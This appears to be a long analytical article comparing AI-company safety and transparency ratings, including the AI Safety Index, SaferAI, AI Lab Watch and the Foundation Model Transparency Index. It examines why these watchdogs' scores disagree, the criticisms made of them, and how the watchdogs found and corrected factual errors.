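| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
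| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine grades would rise, and the number of failing companies would drop from three to one. One of the Institute's main findings for 2026 is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

The rule has the most effect at the bottom of the scale. Most neighboring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, but no grade falls between an F at 0 and a D- at 0.7. xAI got passing grades in three of the six domains and still failed overall with 0.65. DeepSeek scored 0.47, which is closer to a D- than to an F.

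Rounding down makes the letter grades a poor guide to small changes, though it is a reasonable convention and doesn't affect the order of the companies. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, and its grade dropped from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have restored its C+. With fewer reviewers per domain, even fewer changes would have been enough. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore very weak evidence that it became less safe, and the decimal scores are better for comparing editions.

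Letter grades can also hide differences in rank. The Institute reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain, and the table gives no decimal scores for individual domains.

### Why watchdogs disagree about the same company

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the version of AI Lab Watch that Stelling and colleagues cite gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The difference arises partly because SaferAI considers only written commitments, but the published numbers also give some indication of how much each factor contributes.

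Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure for credit ratings is 0.99.

They traced the disagreement to three sources:

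- Scope: the agencies count different things. One includes lobbying, say, and another leaves it out.
- Measurement: the agencies look at the same thing through different indicators. One might judge labor practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases over labor.
- Weight: the agencies give the same thing a different share of the total.

To separate the effects of scope, measurement and weight, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. For any two agencies, they calculated the effect of scope from the categories that only one agency covered. They then recalculated both ratings on the shared categories with identical weights, so any remaining difference had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the difference between the original ratings to weight.

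Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. With a second statistical method, scope was about as important as measurement, but weight was still minor. Agencies disagreed even about simple public facts, such as whether a firm's chief executive and its chair are different people, where the correlation was just 0.59.

Weights also explain little of the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind. In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 table, Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead. Weighting the categories equally would change Google DeepMind's score from 21% to 20% and Meta's from 5% to 4%.

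SaferAI's weights can affect the order, but only because the two companies are so close. Before rounding, Meta has 21.25% and Google DeepMind has 20.25%:

| SaferAI dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% |

If risk treatment counted for 35% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest split equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead. Even if risk treatment were the whole score, its lead would be seven points, less than half its lead on AI Lab Watch.

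Meta's one-point lead is also smaller than the 1.25 points a company gained, under the July 2025 weights, by moving up one level on the criterion about risks in the literature. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about such levels, so it would be sensible to treat Meta and Google DeepMind as tied in SaferAI's ranking. That leaves the question of why the other watchdog rates Google DeepMind far ahead.

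Readers can apply a rough version of Berg and colleagues' method by hand, using the two published tables. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind 16.4 points ahead of Meta, and SaferAI puts Meta 1.0 point ahead of Google DeepMind, so the difference to explain is 17.4 points.

1. Scope: two AI Lab Watch categories, safety research and planning, have no close counterpart in SaferAI's criteria. They contribute 5.5 points to Google DeepMind's lead. Risk governance is mostly particular to SaferAI and contributes 1.0 point to Meta's. Together that makes 6.5 points, or 37% of the gap.
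2. Weight: the other five AI Lab Watch categories roughly match SaferAI's remaining three dimensions. On those three, SaferAI has the companies exactly level, while AI Lab Watch has Google DeepMind ahead by 10.9 points on its five. Giving the five categories equal weights reduces that lead to 9.0 points, so weights explain about 2 points, or 11%.
3. Measurement: the 9.0 points that remain are 51% of the gap.

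These shares closely resemble those for ESG ratings, but partly by luck. The calculation covers only one pair of companies, and someone else could match the categories differently. For instance, SaferAI's governance dimension includes some transparency criteria that overlap with AI Lab Watch's category on sharing information.

The difference in what the two watchdogs measure is clearest in risk assessment. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios in which a model could help cause a catastrophe, and the steps that would lead there. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modeling, the highest score of the twelve companies. Stein-Perlman assessed whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and run experiments on how much the models help people do harm, and he gave Meta 1%. Both scores could be correct if Meta described the dangers fairly well but published very little testing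 for them.

The line between scope and measurement is partly a matter of definition. If a promise to assess risks and an actual assessment are treated as different things, this disagreement is one of scope. Berg and colleagues had the same difficulty. If they had treated only identical indicators as shared, all of the disagreement among ESG agencies would have counted as scope. The finding that weights play a small role is firmer, and it means that watchdogs could agree on every weight and still rank these two companies differently.

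Comparing the AI Safety Index with the Transparency Index makes differences in scope more obvious. The latest edition of the Transparency Index came out in December 2025, as did an edition of the AI Safety Index. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in the AI Safety Index but tied for last of thirteen in the Transparency Index. DeepSeek ranked seventh in the AI Safety Index but was in the middle group of the Transparency Index, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. These results don't conflict, because disclosing how a model was built is a different activity from managing its dangers.

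Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency scored a firm highly in one category, it tended to score that firm highly in the others. This "rater effect", often called a halo effect, explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It could plausibly occur in the AI ratings, especially where the same person grades a company on several subjects. One person graded everything on AI Lab Watch. For SaferAI, one researcher gave the initial scores in three of the four dimensions, and two others then reviewed them. Anthropic's lead in five of the Index's six domains might be partly due to a good general reputation among the reviewers. It might equally be because Anthropic does better in those domains, and the published averages are too coarse to distinguish between these explanations.

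### Coming first and being safe

Anthropic has the top score from SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, but that doesn't mean its graders think it is safe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal sat on the panel whose grades put Anthropic first in July 2026. In a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the results, he called AI companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous." Another panelist, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said companies were now planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

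The comments and the ranking are compatible because the ranking compares Anthropic with the other companies in the Index, while Krueger and Russell compared the industry with a standard of safety that every company might fail. A company could have no credible plan for keeping control of very capable AI and still have better whistleblower protection and more thorough testing than its rivals.

The Index's grades are partly judgments against a standard. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers to grade companies on absolute scales, not against each other, so the leader could get a C+, or every company could get an F. Anthropic's grade is a D+ in existential safety, the subject closest to Krueger's complaint. The reviewers called the companies' constructive efforts in that domain "entirely inadequate."

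Understanding an absolute score requires knowing the standard behind it, and the watchdogs' standards differ. At SaferAI, 100% would be a framework that fully applies the risk management of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Stelling and colleagues intended this standard to be aspirational, and they note that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Anthropic's 34% is therefore not equivalent to a failing exam mark. Judging it against the 51% peer ceiling, of which it is two-thirds, is too generous if the question is whether the public is safe, because that ceiling reflects only what companies have already been willing to write.

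The top of AI Lab Watch's scale is less clear. A reader commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The closest answer is that a company would score 100% by doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list, which he said wasn't exhaustive.

For these reasons, comparing Anthropic's C+, 34% and 27% can't show which watchdog is the strictest. Ranks are easier to compare across watchdogs, and they are mostly what someone choosing between two companies needs. But a company's rank also depends on which other companies are rated and how well they do. Alibaba Cloud ranked eighth of eight in the December 2025 Index with a score of 0.98. In July 2026 its score was down to 0.87, but it rose to sixth of nine because xAI and DeepSeek had fallen further and Mistral had joined below it.

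## Criticism from readers and experts, and what the watchdogs did with it

A reader can show that a watchdog got a fact wrong by pointing to the right document, but no document can settle a dispute about which indicators belong in a rating or how much each should count. The most detailed disputes of this kind concern AI Lab Watch and the first Transparency Index. Criticism of the AI Safety Index's indicators has been briefer.

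### The launch of AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch in April 2024 on two online forums where many readers worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He called it a beta version and asked people to tell him what was wrong or missing and which criteria would be better. He had originally hoped the site would attract public attention, but some weeks before the announcement he had concluded that it wasn't on track to do so. He launched it anyway, largely to learn from the feedback whether to continue.

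The most thorough criticism came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In one long comment, he went through the scorecard category by category and said he wouldn't read the replies because he had a lot to do that day. Stein-Perlman thanked him, mentioned some factual disagreements, and said he would consider writing a detailed defense if the comment made other readers suspect that the project was full of mistakes. No defense appeared in the thread, so several of the objections never got a specific answer.

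Hendrycks thought the scorecard gave too much weight to rogue AI, meaning systems that escape their developers' control, and too little to dangers such as biological weapons. The site described its subject as extreme risks in general, and he wanted it to be upfront about its narrower focus. He also thought the scorecard handled rogue AI badly. A model might escape during training, so he would have given safeguards at that stage about half the priority. He would also have looked at companies' plans for automating AI research.

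Stein-Perlman did not answer these points. By July 2025 he stated on the front page of AI Lab Watch that he was worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. This made his perspective clearer, though it didn't single out rogue AI. He still gave rogue AI more weight, with 21% for preventing risks from scheming and 12% for preventing misuse.

Hendrycks had the better argument about labeling. His argument about weights is harder to judge because it depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is, but changing the weights may not affect the results much. Swapping those two weights in the July 2025 scorecard would raise Anthropic's total from 27.5% to 28.3% and lower Google DeepMind's from 21.0% to 20.7%.

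### Promises, practice and Microsoft's 1%

The scorecard gave companies points for voluntary commitments. Hendrycks objected that these are easy to break and that nobody should trust them. Stein-Perlman didn't answer this objection, but he was skeptical of at least one promise himself. On the other forum, a reader wanted OpenAI to get more credit for committing 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. With computing power growing so fast, that might be very little by 2027.

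OpenAI dissolved the team within weeks of the launch, and another reader asked whether the company's score for alignment work would now drop to zero. The retreat from pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 also supports Hendrycks. But a watchdog that ignored promises entirely would treat a company that had written down when it would stop the same as one that had written nothing, even though only the first could later be caught breaking its word. Some credit for promises seems reasonable if the watchdog takes it away when a company breaks them.

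Hendrycks was less convincing about Microsoft, which had scored 1% for risk assessment. He found the score surprising because all the companies had made the White House commitments and were also under a presidential order to check for these hazards. This argument fits badly with his own view that voluntary commitments deserve no trust. Stein-Perlman did not answer this objection either.

Wang and colleagues later found published evidence for only about half of what the sixteen companies had promised the White House, so signing is weak evidence of what a company does. But Microsoft tied for first place in their study, with 83%. AI Lab Watch asked about more specific practices, and the study used evidence from up to eight months after the launch, so both results could be right. Hendrycks gave a poor reason for doubting the 1%, but the score may still have been too low.

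He also disliked how the scorecard rewarded research on "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Having someone work on it earned a company twice as many points as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, even if the company didn't use the research on the large models it released. Hendrycks argued that the same work also earned points in two other categories, so the scorecard counted it three times. This is probably his strongest objection, because anyone could check it against the published criteria without agreeing on which risks matter most. Stein-Perlman didn't reply to it in the thread.

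### The penalty for releasing weights

Hendrycks complained that the deployment category seemed to penalize companies for letting people download their model weights, which he said was not clearly bad for the models of the time. If the category was mainly a penalty for that, he wanted it labeled that way.

A reader who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch initially thought Hendrycks was wrong, but agreed with him after looking at the criteria again. One criterion allowed for a company that released weights, provided it had named a risk-assessment result that would make it stop. But other criteria in the category required measures such as checking customers' identities, which a company can't consistently impose on people who have downloaded its model. Some of the measures also weren't worth taking for models that posed little risk.

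Stein-Perlman conceded the point. He explained that he hadn't put much effort into it because he didn't think it would change any company's score. He suggested giving the points either for using a safeguard or for showing that the company was ready to use it once its models reached a reasonable danger threshold.

This would have fixed the unfairness, but a company might again have earned points just by saying what it would do later. A commenter thought that promises should never be enough for security, and that a company should have to demonstrate that its weights are safe. The reader who had reviewed the draft suspected that any scorecard requiring specific countermeasures would be somewhat arbitrary. Stein-Perlman answered that capturing every nuance would make the criteria harder to read, though he admitted that his could be both more nuanced and easier to read.

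### Security scores that looked backward

Hendrycks thought that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, since a large company that runs cloud services has spent years learning to protect valuable data. The scores seemed to him to have this backward. Stein-Perlman said he had the same impression, but didn't know how to assess the quality of security using objective criteria and public information. He had put disclaimers about this in several places on the site, and asked for criteria that would show what Google did well. One reply mentioned that Google reliably used physical security keys for logins, but nobody provided a checklist of such criteria.

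Hendrycks had shown that neither people who knew the industry nor the author believed the ranking, but not that it was wrong, because experience with security in general doesn't prove that a company protects its model weights well. Given those doubts, it would probably have been better to publish no security score. In the rebuilt scorecard, Google DeepMind scored 5% and Anthropic 3% for preparing for extreme security, which removed the implausible ranking but gave readers little information about either company.

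The scorecard gave 30% of its internal governance points for whistleblower policies and 20% for not making employees sign agreements against criticizing the company. Hendrycks thought this neglected the constraints on older, larger companies, whose leaders can't as easily make decisions alone. He asked why a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee earned no points.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition partly supports each of them. Three of its four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so Stein-Perlman's emphasis on it no longer looks odd. But the Institute also told Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up independent audits, measures of the kind Hendrycks had found missing from AI Lab Watch. It was unclear to the Institute which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives, so belonging to a large, established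 company evidently doesn't settle whether a developer is well governed.

Several smaller requests from readers correspond to something on the later site:

| What a reader wanted in April 2024 | Stein-Perlman's answer | AI Lab Watch in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Call the developers companies, since "lab" suggests small research projects | Sympathetic; said he might change it | The text says "AI companies", but the site kept its name |
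| Recognize that Meta publishes many alignment papers | No specific answer | Meta has 28% for boosting safety research |
| Add a category for transparency | Asked what companies could usefully publish | A category for sharing information about risks, with 8% of the weight |
| Say who runs the site | No answer in the thread | The introduction gives his name and his main worry |

Stein-Perlman rebuilt the whole scorecard in between, so the match doesn't prove that the comments caused these changes.

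Hendrycks also wanted companies scored on how they behave toward legislation. His organization had co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed, and had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. He had an obvious interest, but the suggestion was reasonable because lobbying against a safety law can undo much of the good that companies do voluntarily. Stein-Perlman offered to link to a good account of companies' lobbying, and perhaps defer to it, if someone had one. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for this.

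Finally, Hendrycks found the scorecard too quirky to put social pressure on companies. Stein-Perlman seems to have agreed that his site wasn't built for that. In the other thread, he wrote that a project designed to attract attention would need criteria that more people could accept, less focus on existential risk, a credible organization behind it, and recognized experts to do the scoring. He expected someone to start one soon. The Future of Life Institute published its first Index about seven months later, with an expert panel, though it kept existential safety as a full domain.

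### What 37% means

When Stein-Perlman relaunched the site in May 2025, he again asked for criticism, and in AI Lab Watch's announcement he pointed readers to a chat button on the site. The public comments this time were mostly about the scores, partly because he had written that he didn't feel great about them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a reader who worked at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many of them. Stein-Perlman defended them as much better than nothing and said he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

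Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown by company but called it silly to give scores based on guesswork. Votes disagreeing with this outnumbered votes agreeing by 14. He asked under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* what a score like 37% meant, and none of those who disagreed answered.

Oliver Habryka, who had helped to design the site, defended the numbers as a way for readers to find information. He wrote that readers would otherwise face a huge amount of prose. The numbers let a reader look for a category where companies differ a lot, or for an unusually high or low score, and click there for the details. In the planning row in July 2025, for example, Google DeepMind had 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four companies 0%, so a reader could see immediately that only two cells were likely to contain much.

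This is a good reason to put some kind of score in each cell. It is a weaker reason to use percentages, because four shades of one color would have led the reader to the same two cells. It also does little to justify the overall score, since readers don't need a weighted total to find their way around a table. "Guesswork" was too harsh a word for scores based on listed criteria and public evidence, but Lindström's question about 37% was fair.

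### EleutherAI's critique of the Transparency Index

The first Transparency Index drew more organized criticism. On October 26, 2023, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). A revised version is on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops openly available language models. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the Index, or belonged to institutions that had.

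The critics argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent if its developers release the model, the training data and the evaluation methods, because other people can then check what the developers say. By the critics' count, releasing the weights and the data was worth only 3 of the 100 points. OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made GPT-4, yet the model earned half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model. The critics wrote that a researcher would have given it zero.

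A reader called Nathan, evidently Nathan Lambert, had raised the same problem under the Index team's announcement, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023). The team agreed that open developers were far ahead in disclosing how they built their models. But it had deliberately defined transparency more broadly, to include a model's effects after release, and GPT-4 satisfied many of the broader indicators.

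Part of the dispute is about who needs the information. Someone who has the model's weights can test the developer's statements about its abilities, and no document from the developer is an equal substitute. But they can't learn from the weights what the data workers earned or how many people use the model, so the team had good reasons to ask about both access and documentation. Its decision to score every item equally is harder to defend, because access to the model counted about as much as any single fact in a document, even though outsiders need that access to check many of the other facts.

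The critics also argued that writing about possible harms does not make a developer more transparent, just as handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries does not make a gun company more transparent. This comparison works for general warnings but less well for a developer's tests of its own model, since only the developer has those results.

Critics also complained that some topics had several indicators. For example, a company could earn separate points for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them, and having outsiders evaluate them. Hendrycks later made a similar complaint about AI Lab Watch. Here, though, the overlap plausibly serves to give more points to a company that does more, which a single yes-or-no question can't do. But the critics were right that readers deserved an explanation of the extra weight this gave to limitations.

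### How the critics rescored BLOOM-Z

BLOOM-Z is a multilingual language model from BigScience, an open research collaboration. The Index team scored it as the flagship model of Hugging Face, the company that hosts it. It came second, between Meta with 54 points and OpenAI with 48. The critics published a spreadsheet of their own scores, giving BLOOM-Z 87% in the original critique and 85% in the revision.

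The critics restored some points because they said the team had overlooked evidence. The team marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, but the BLOOM-Z paper says who did, and the model's documentation links to that paper. The critics reported a similar mistake about its training data. Errors like these are easy to check, and are the most damaging part of the critique because the team had presented its search procedure as rigorous.

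Other points depended on what counted as an answer. The team wanted a policy on permitted users and uses, and the critics thought BLOOM-Z's license, which restricts what people may do with the model, should count as one. They found at least seven points that BLOOM-Z had wrongly lost in this way.

They also identified more than ten questions that made no sense for a free research model. Hugging Face can't know which industries use a model that anyone can download, and trying to find out would mean monitoring people who never agreed to it. BLOOM-Z also lost seven points on questions about user data. The Index team told the critics privately that it would award those points if a developer disclosed that it doesn't store or sell user data. A company can easily do that before the next edition, but this didn't help researchers who had finished their project before anyone wrote the questions.

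The inapplicable questions can't account for most of the difference between the two scores. Removing ten of them from the total, without adding any points, would have raised BLOOM-Z to 60% at most. To reach 85%, the critics had to award many more points, either for evidence they thought the team had missed or for questions they thought didn't apply. They or their institutions had helped make the project they were grading, so the 85% needs as much checking as the original score.

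Open developers outscored closed ones on the Index, which also complicates the charge that it was biased against open models. In the journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that open developers averaged 53% on the resources behind a model, against 9% for closed ones, and led even on downstream use, by 49% to 43%. The critics knew that open models had scored higher, and replied that the true gap must be larger still. They could be right, since an index can be biased against open developers and still score them higher. But a reader who used the Index to choose between open and closed developers would usually have been led to the open ones, so any bias did less harm than the word suggests.

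### The replies, and what changed

The private messages led the critics to correct their own work. They had originally written that the Index didn't reward developers for releasing weights. The team replied that open weights helped a developer score on six indicators. In the revision, the critics admitted overlooking one of them, the indicator for full access to the model, and said they regretted it. They also pointed out that OpenAI had earned the other five for GPT-4 without releasing the model's weights, so most of their argument still held.

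They softened the revision in other ways. They removed a sentence calling the Index, if governments adopted it as regulation, a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets to shape its own rules. They also took out a passage about the wages and locations of data workers, which had argued that the researchers who did this work on BLOOM-Z shouldn't have to publish their salaries. (The revision still refers to that passage as something "already mentioned".)

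Lambert reported that Shayne Longpre, one of the people behind the Index, had privately acknowledged flaws in its method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency rather than wait.

The peer-reviewed version of the Index appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2025 with the same headline results as in 2023, a top score of 54 and an average of 37. The team clearly didn't accept the rescoring of BLOOM-Z to 85%, which would have put it above Meta at the top and raised the average to at least 40. Bommasani and colleagues explain in a footnote that BigScience built BLOOM-Z and that they scored Hugging Face because they wanted a company they could follow over time, but this doesn't answer the complaint that a research project shouldn't be graded with questions meant for a company.

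The second edition kept all 100 indicators, but the team now gathered evidence by asking developers to report on themselves. This was a good remedy for overlooked documents, because the people who knew where the documents were had to point to them. The journal also published that edition, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025). For the third edition, Wan and colleagues introduced new indicators. The team avoided the question of how to grade a research collaboration by including only companies, 13 in all. As a result, a project like BLOOM-Z now gets no public credit for its openness.

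The critics' most pessimistic prediction was that the Index would become a "pay-to-win" game, in which large companies hire people to write documents that satisfy the checklist but are of little use to anyone. They cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Writing documents did seem to help the three top scorers in 2025. But two of them, Writer and AI21 Labs, are startups, and much richer companies scored lower, so size evidently mattered less than the critics feared. The scores don't show whether the reports are useful.

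### Objections to the AI Safety Index

The argument about open weights resumed in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. It said that its business customers can download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the models. It also said that having a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Axios did not quote a response from the Institute to these points.

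Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as the one on how a company protects its models' safeguards from fine-tuning (further training that could remove them). A company that lets anyone download and retrain its model can hardly score well on that. The Institute could reply that this is a real danger and that a safety rating should reflect it. That is probably right for the most capable models, but less clearly right for weaker ones.

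But openness doesn't explain Mistral's last place. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release models for download, and all three scored higher. Mistral got an F in five of the six domains, and the Institute criticized it for having no published safety framework and for leaders who play down the risks of advanced AI. Mistral could publish a framework without making its models less open. The indicator on fine-tuning is in the domain on current harms, and even a C in that whole domain would have raised Mistral's overall score to only about 0.66, still an F.

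Axios raised a different concern, that several panel members share serious worries about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute says it chose its first panel mainly from universities to reduce conflicts of interest. That makes financial ties to the industry less likely, but it doesn't produce a range of opinion. A panel with more skeptics of catastrophic risk might well have given higher grades for existential safety, where six of the nine companies failed. Such a panel would be less likely to reverse the companies' ranking, because those with the best grades in that domain also lead in most of the others.

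Some of the indicators are open to objection. Two of the ten under information sharing concern the Institute's own activities: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The Institute organized that statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Answering a survey shares information, but endorsing a statement does so only if one counts a company's policy views as information. A company that disclosed everything could still decline to sign because it disagreed. EleutherAI had similarly complained that the Transparency Index rewarded other good things as if they were transparency.

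If a reviewer weighted the domain's indicators evenly, these two would make up about 3% of the total score. Even a smaller difference can change one of the Institute's letter grades, as when OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Reviewers can ignore an indicator they think doesn't belong, which protects the grades from bad indicators, but readers can't tell whether any reviewer has done so.

The Institute has answered some criticism by adding material, such as the summaries of Chinese regulation. It is slower to remove material because it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time.

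### Which channels catch which flaws

People with a stake in a rating seem best at finding evidence the watchdog missed. The BLOOM-Z researchers knew their own documentation, so they could say exactly which link the Index team should have followed. Their worst mistake was about the Index itself, which they knew less well. Companies have a similar advantage when a watchdog shows them draft scores. Before the first Transparency Index came out, all ten developers responded to the team, and eight contested particular scores.

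Open comments were better at finding blind spots and bad framing. In one thread, readers of AI Lab Watch suggested giving credit for conduct toward legislation, adding a category for transparency, and letting people try different weights. Stein-Perlman quickly made a spreadsheet that anyone could copy to try their own weights. Some of its totals were a point higher than the site's, which is how he noticed that the site was rounding down. The chat button may have produced equally good criticism, but other readers couldn't see it or argue with it.

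The criticism in a comment thread also depends on who reads the forum. *Akash's Shortform*, a series of posts on one of these forums, suspected that people had welcomed AI Lab Watch partly because it didn't threaten the companies' interests, especially those of Anthropic, then the favorite of many senior safety researchers. This is one person's impression, and Akash also thought that criticizing the companies had become less taboo. Still, the launch thread gives some reason to take the suspicion seriously. Readers who already believe a ranking have less reason to look for mistakes in it, and one supporter in the thread wrote that people worried about AI risk often couldn't explain exactly how Anthropic was better than OpenAI.

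Experts whom a watchdog consults before publication can catch flaws before the public sees them, but they miss some too. The reader who reviewed AI Lab Watch before its launch took part of the blame for missing the problem with open weights. The Transparency Index has had a more formal arrangement, an advisory board, since its first edition. Stanford CRFM planned for the board to meet the team regularly to discuss how to measure transparency and how to compute and present the scores. EleutherAI raised these same questions, and a board can address them before the team has published a ranking that it feels obliged to defend.

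Journal review is the slowest of these channels, and for the first Transparency Index it ended sixteen months after the launch. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* mainly asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Reviewers applying these criteria can make a team explain its search procedure or state its limitations. They have less reason to object that releasing the weights should be worth more than one point, because a paper can accurately describe a scoring choice even if the choice is wrong.

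## How factual errors are found and corrected

Watchdogs search for evidence across many websites and documents, so they sometimes miss things. For the first Transparency Index in 2023, two researchers scored each company separately on each indicator and disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 scores, usually because one of them had overlooked evidence or they had read an indicator's definition differently. They agreed on the other 85%, but since most of the scores were zeros, two people handing out points at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 55% of the time.

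Double scoring catches mistakes that only one scorer makes. If both scorers miss a document, someone else, usually the company, has to point it out.

### Anthropic's three extra points

In 2024 Stein-Perlman sent AI companies written questions about their safety practices. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied with corrections to AI Lab Watch and with two facts about Anthropic's policies that weren't public. Stein-Perlman posted both facts on a forum and raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48.

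Stein-Perlman was disappointed that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned evaluating models only during training and fine-tuning, and not once they were in use. Hatfield-Dodds explained that the omission was a drafting error. Anthropic had meant its commitment to evaluate models every three months to continue after release, had acted on that basis all along, and had clarified the wording for the next version.

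The other fact was about how staff can raise safety concerns. Stein-Perlman thought companies should let them go to the board, anonymously if they wished. Anthropic had promised a policy for reporting breaches of its rules. Hatfield-Dodds said that the company had recently formalized this policy, that the policy met Stein-Perlman's criteria, and that the next version of the Responsible Scaling Policy would describe it.

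Neither of these was really a mistake by Stein-Perlman. He had read the passage on testing accurately, and the error in it was Anthropic's. He couldn't have known about the reporting policy. In both cases he had only an employee's word for practices that outsiders couldn't inspect, which is weaker evidence than a published document. Posting the reply at least put the statements on record, so people could check them against the next version. It might have been better to post the reply at once but raise the score only when the new text came out.

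That criticism may not apply, though, because Stein-Perlman didn't say which changes produced the three points. They could have come entirely from Hatfield-Dodds's other corrections. Stein-Perlman also said he hadn't finished working through the feedback, so the 48 was provisional.

### Why answering raises a score

Stein-Perlman had not received substantive corrections from any other company at that point. This uneven feedback biases scores in favor of companies that reply. A watchdog's most common mistake is to miss evidence, which makes a score too low, and a company can recover the lost points by sending a correction. Two companies with identical practices can therefore get different scores because only one has an employee who reads the scorecard and writes in.

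An experiment by Wan and colleagues gives some idea of how much a watchdog misses. For the six companies without reports of their own in the 2025 Transparency Index, the researchers compared their own findings with those of their AI agent. Out of 100 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on an average of 8.

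Some of these finds would not have changed a score, so 13 is not an estimate of lost points. But they suggest that a careful team working from public documents could easily score a company several points too low if the company does not respond.

The agent was most useful for questions about how people use a model, where the evidence is scattered across many pages. It added almost nothing on how companies build their models, probably because answering those questions requires reading a few long documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything it found. Still, a second search like this may be the best remedy for the bias, because it helps the companies that never reply.

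Showing a company its draft scores is less effective at catching errors in the company's favor, because the company has much more reason to report a missing point than an undeserved one. Rivals, employees and journalists could report undeserved points, but if the watchdog shows the draft only to the company, it won't hear from them until after publication.

### The Transparency Index's right of reply

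A "right of reply" lets a company see its draft scores and dispute them before or after publication. All three editions of the Transparency Index have offered one before publication, but what companies could do with it has changed a lot.

In 2023 the team sent leaders at each of the ten companies their 100 draft scores, with a source and a justification for each. The companies had two weeks to reply and could contest a score only by pointing to information that was already public on September 15, 2023. Eight companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each, and their total scores rose by an average of 1.25 points.

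In most cases, the team kept its original score. Many of the objections came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and the team clarified its definitions and justifications. Its promise to keep the correspondence private may have encouraged companies to be frank, but it also meant that readers couldn't judge whether the team had been right to reject the other objections.

Letting companies contest their scores did not catch every error. Hugging Face was among the companies that did so, yet critics at EleutherAI still found overlooked evidence about BLOOM-Z after publication. The team had written to Hugging Face's leaders, but the people who knew the model's documentation best belonged to a much wider research collaboration.

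In a footnote to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) question whether a company has been transparent about information that a thorough search can't find. This is a reasonable defense for missing a fact that a company buried in an obscure filing. It is weaker for BLOOM-Z, whose documentation linked to the paper containing the answer that the search missed.

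In 2024 companies submitted their own evidence, and the reply stage took several weeks, with emails and video meetings. Companies could now support an objection by disclosing something new. They also checked the final reports and approved their release. Bommasani and colleagues improved the published reports by showing where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point, so a reader who disagrees with the decision can see what the company offered.

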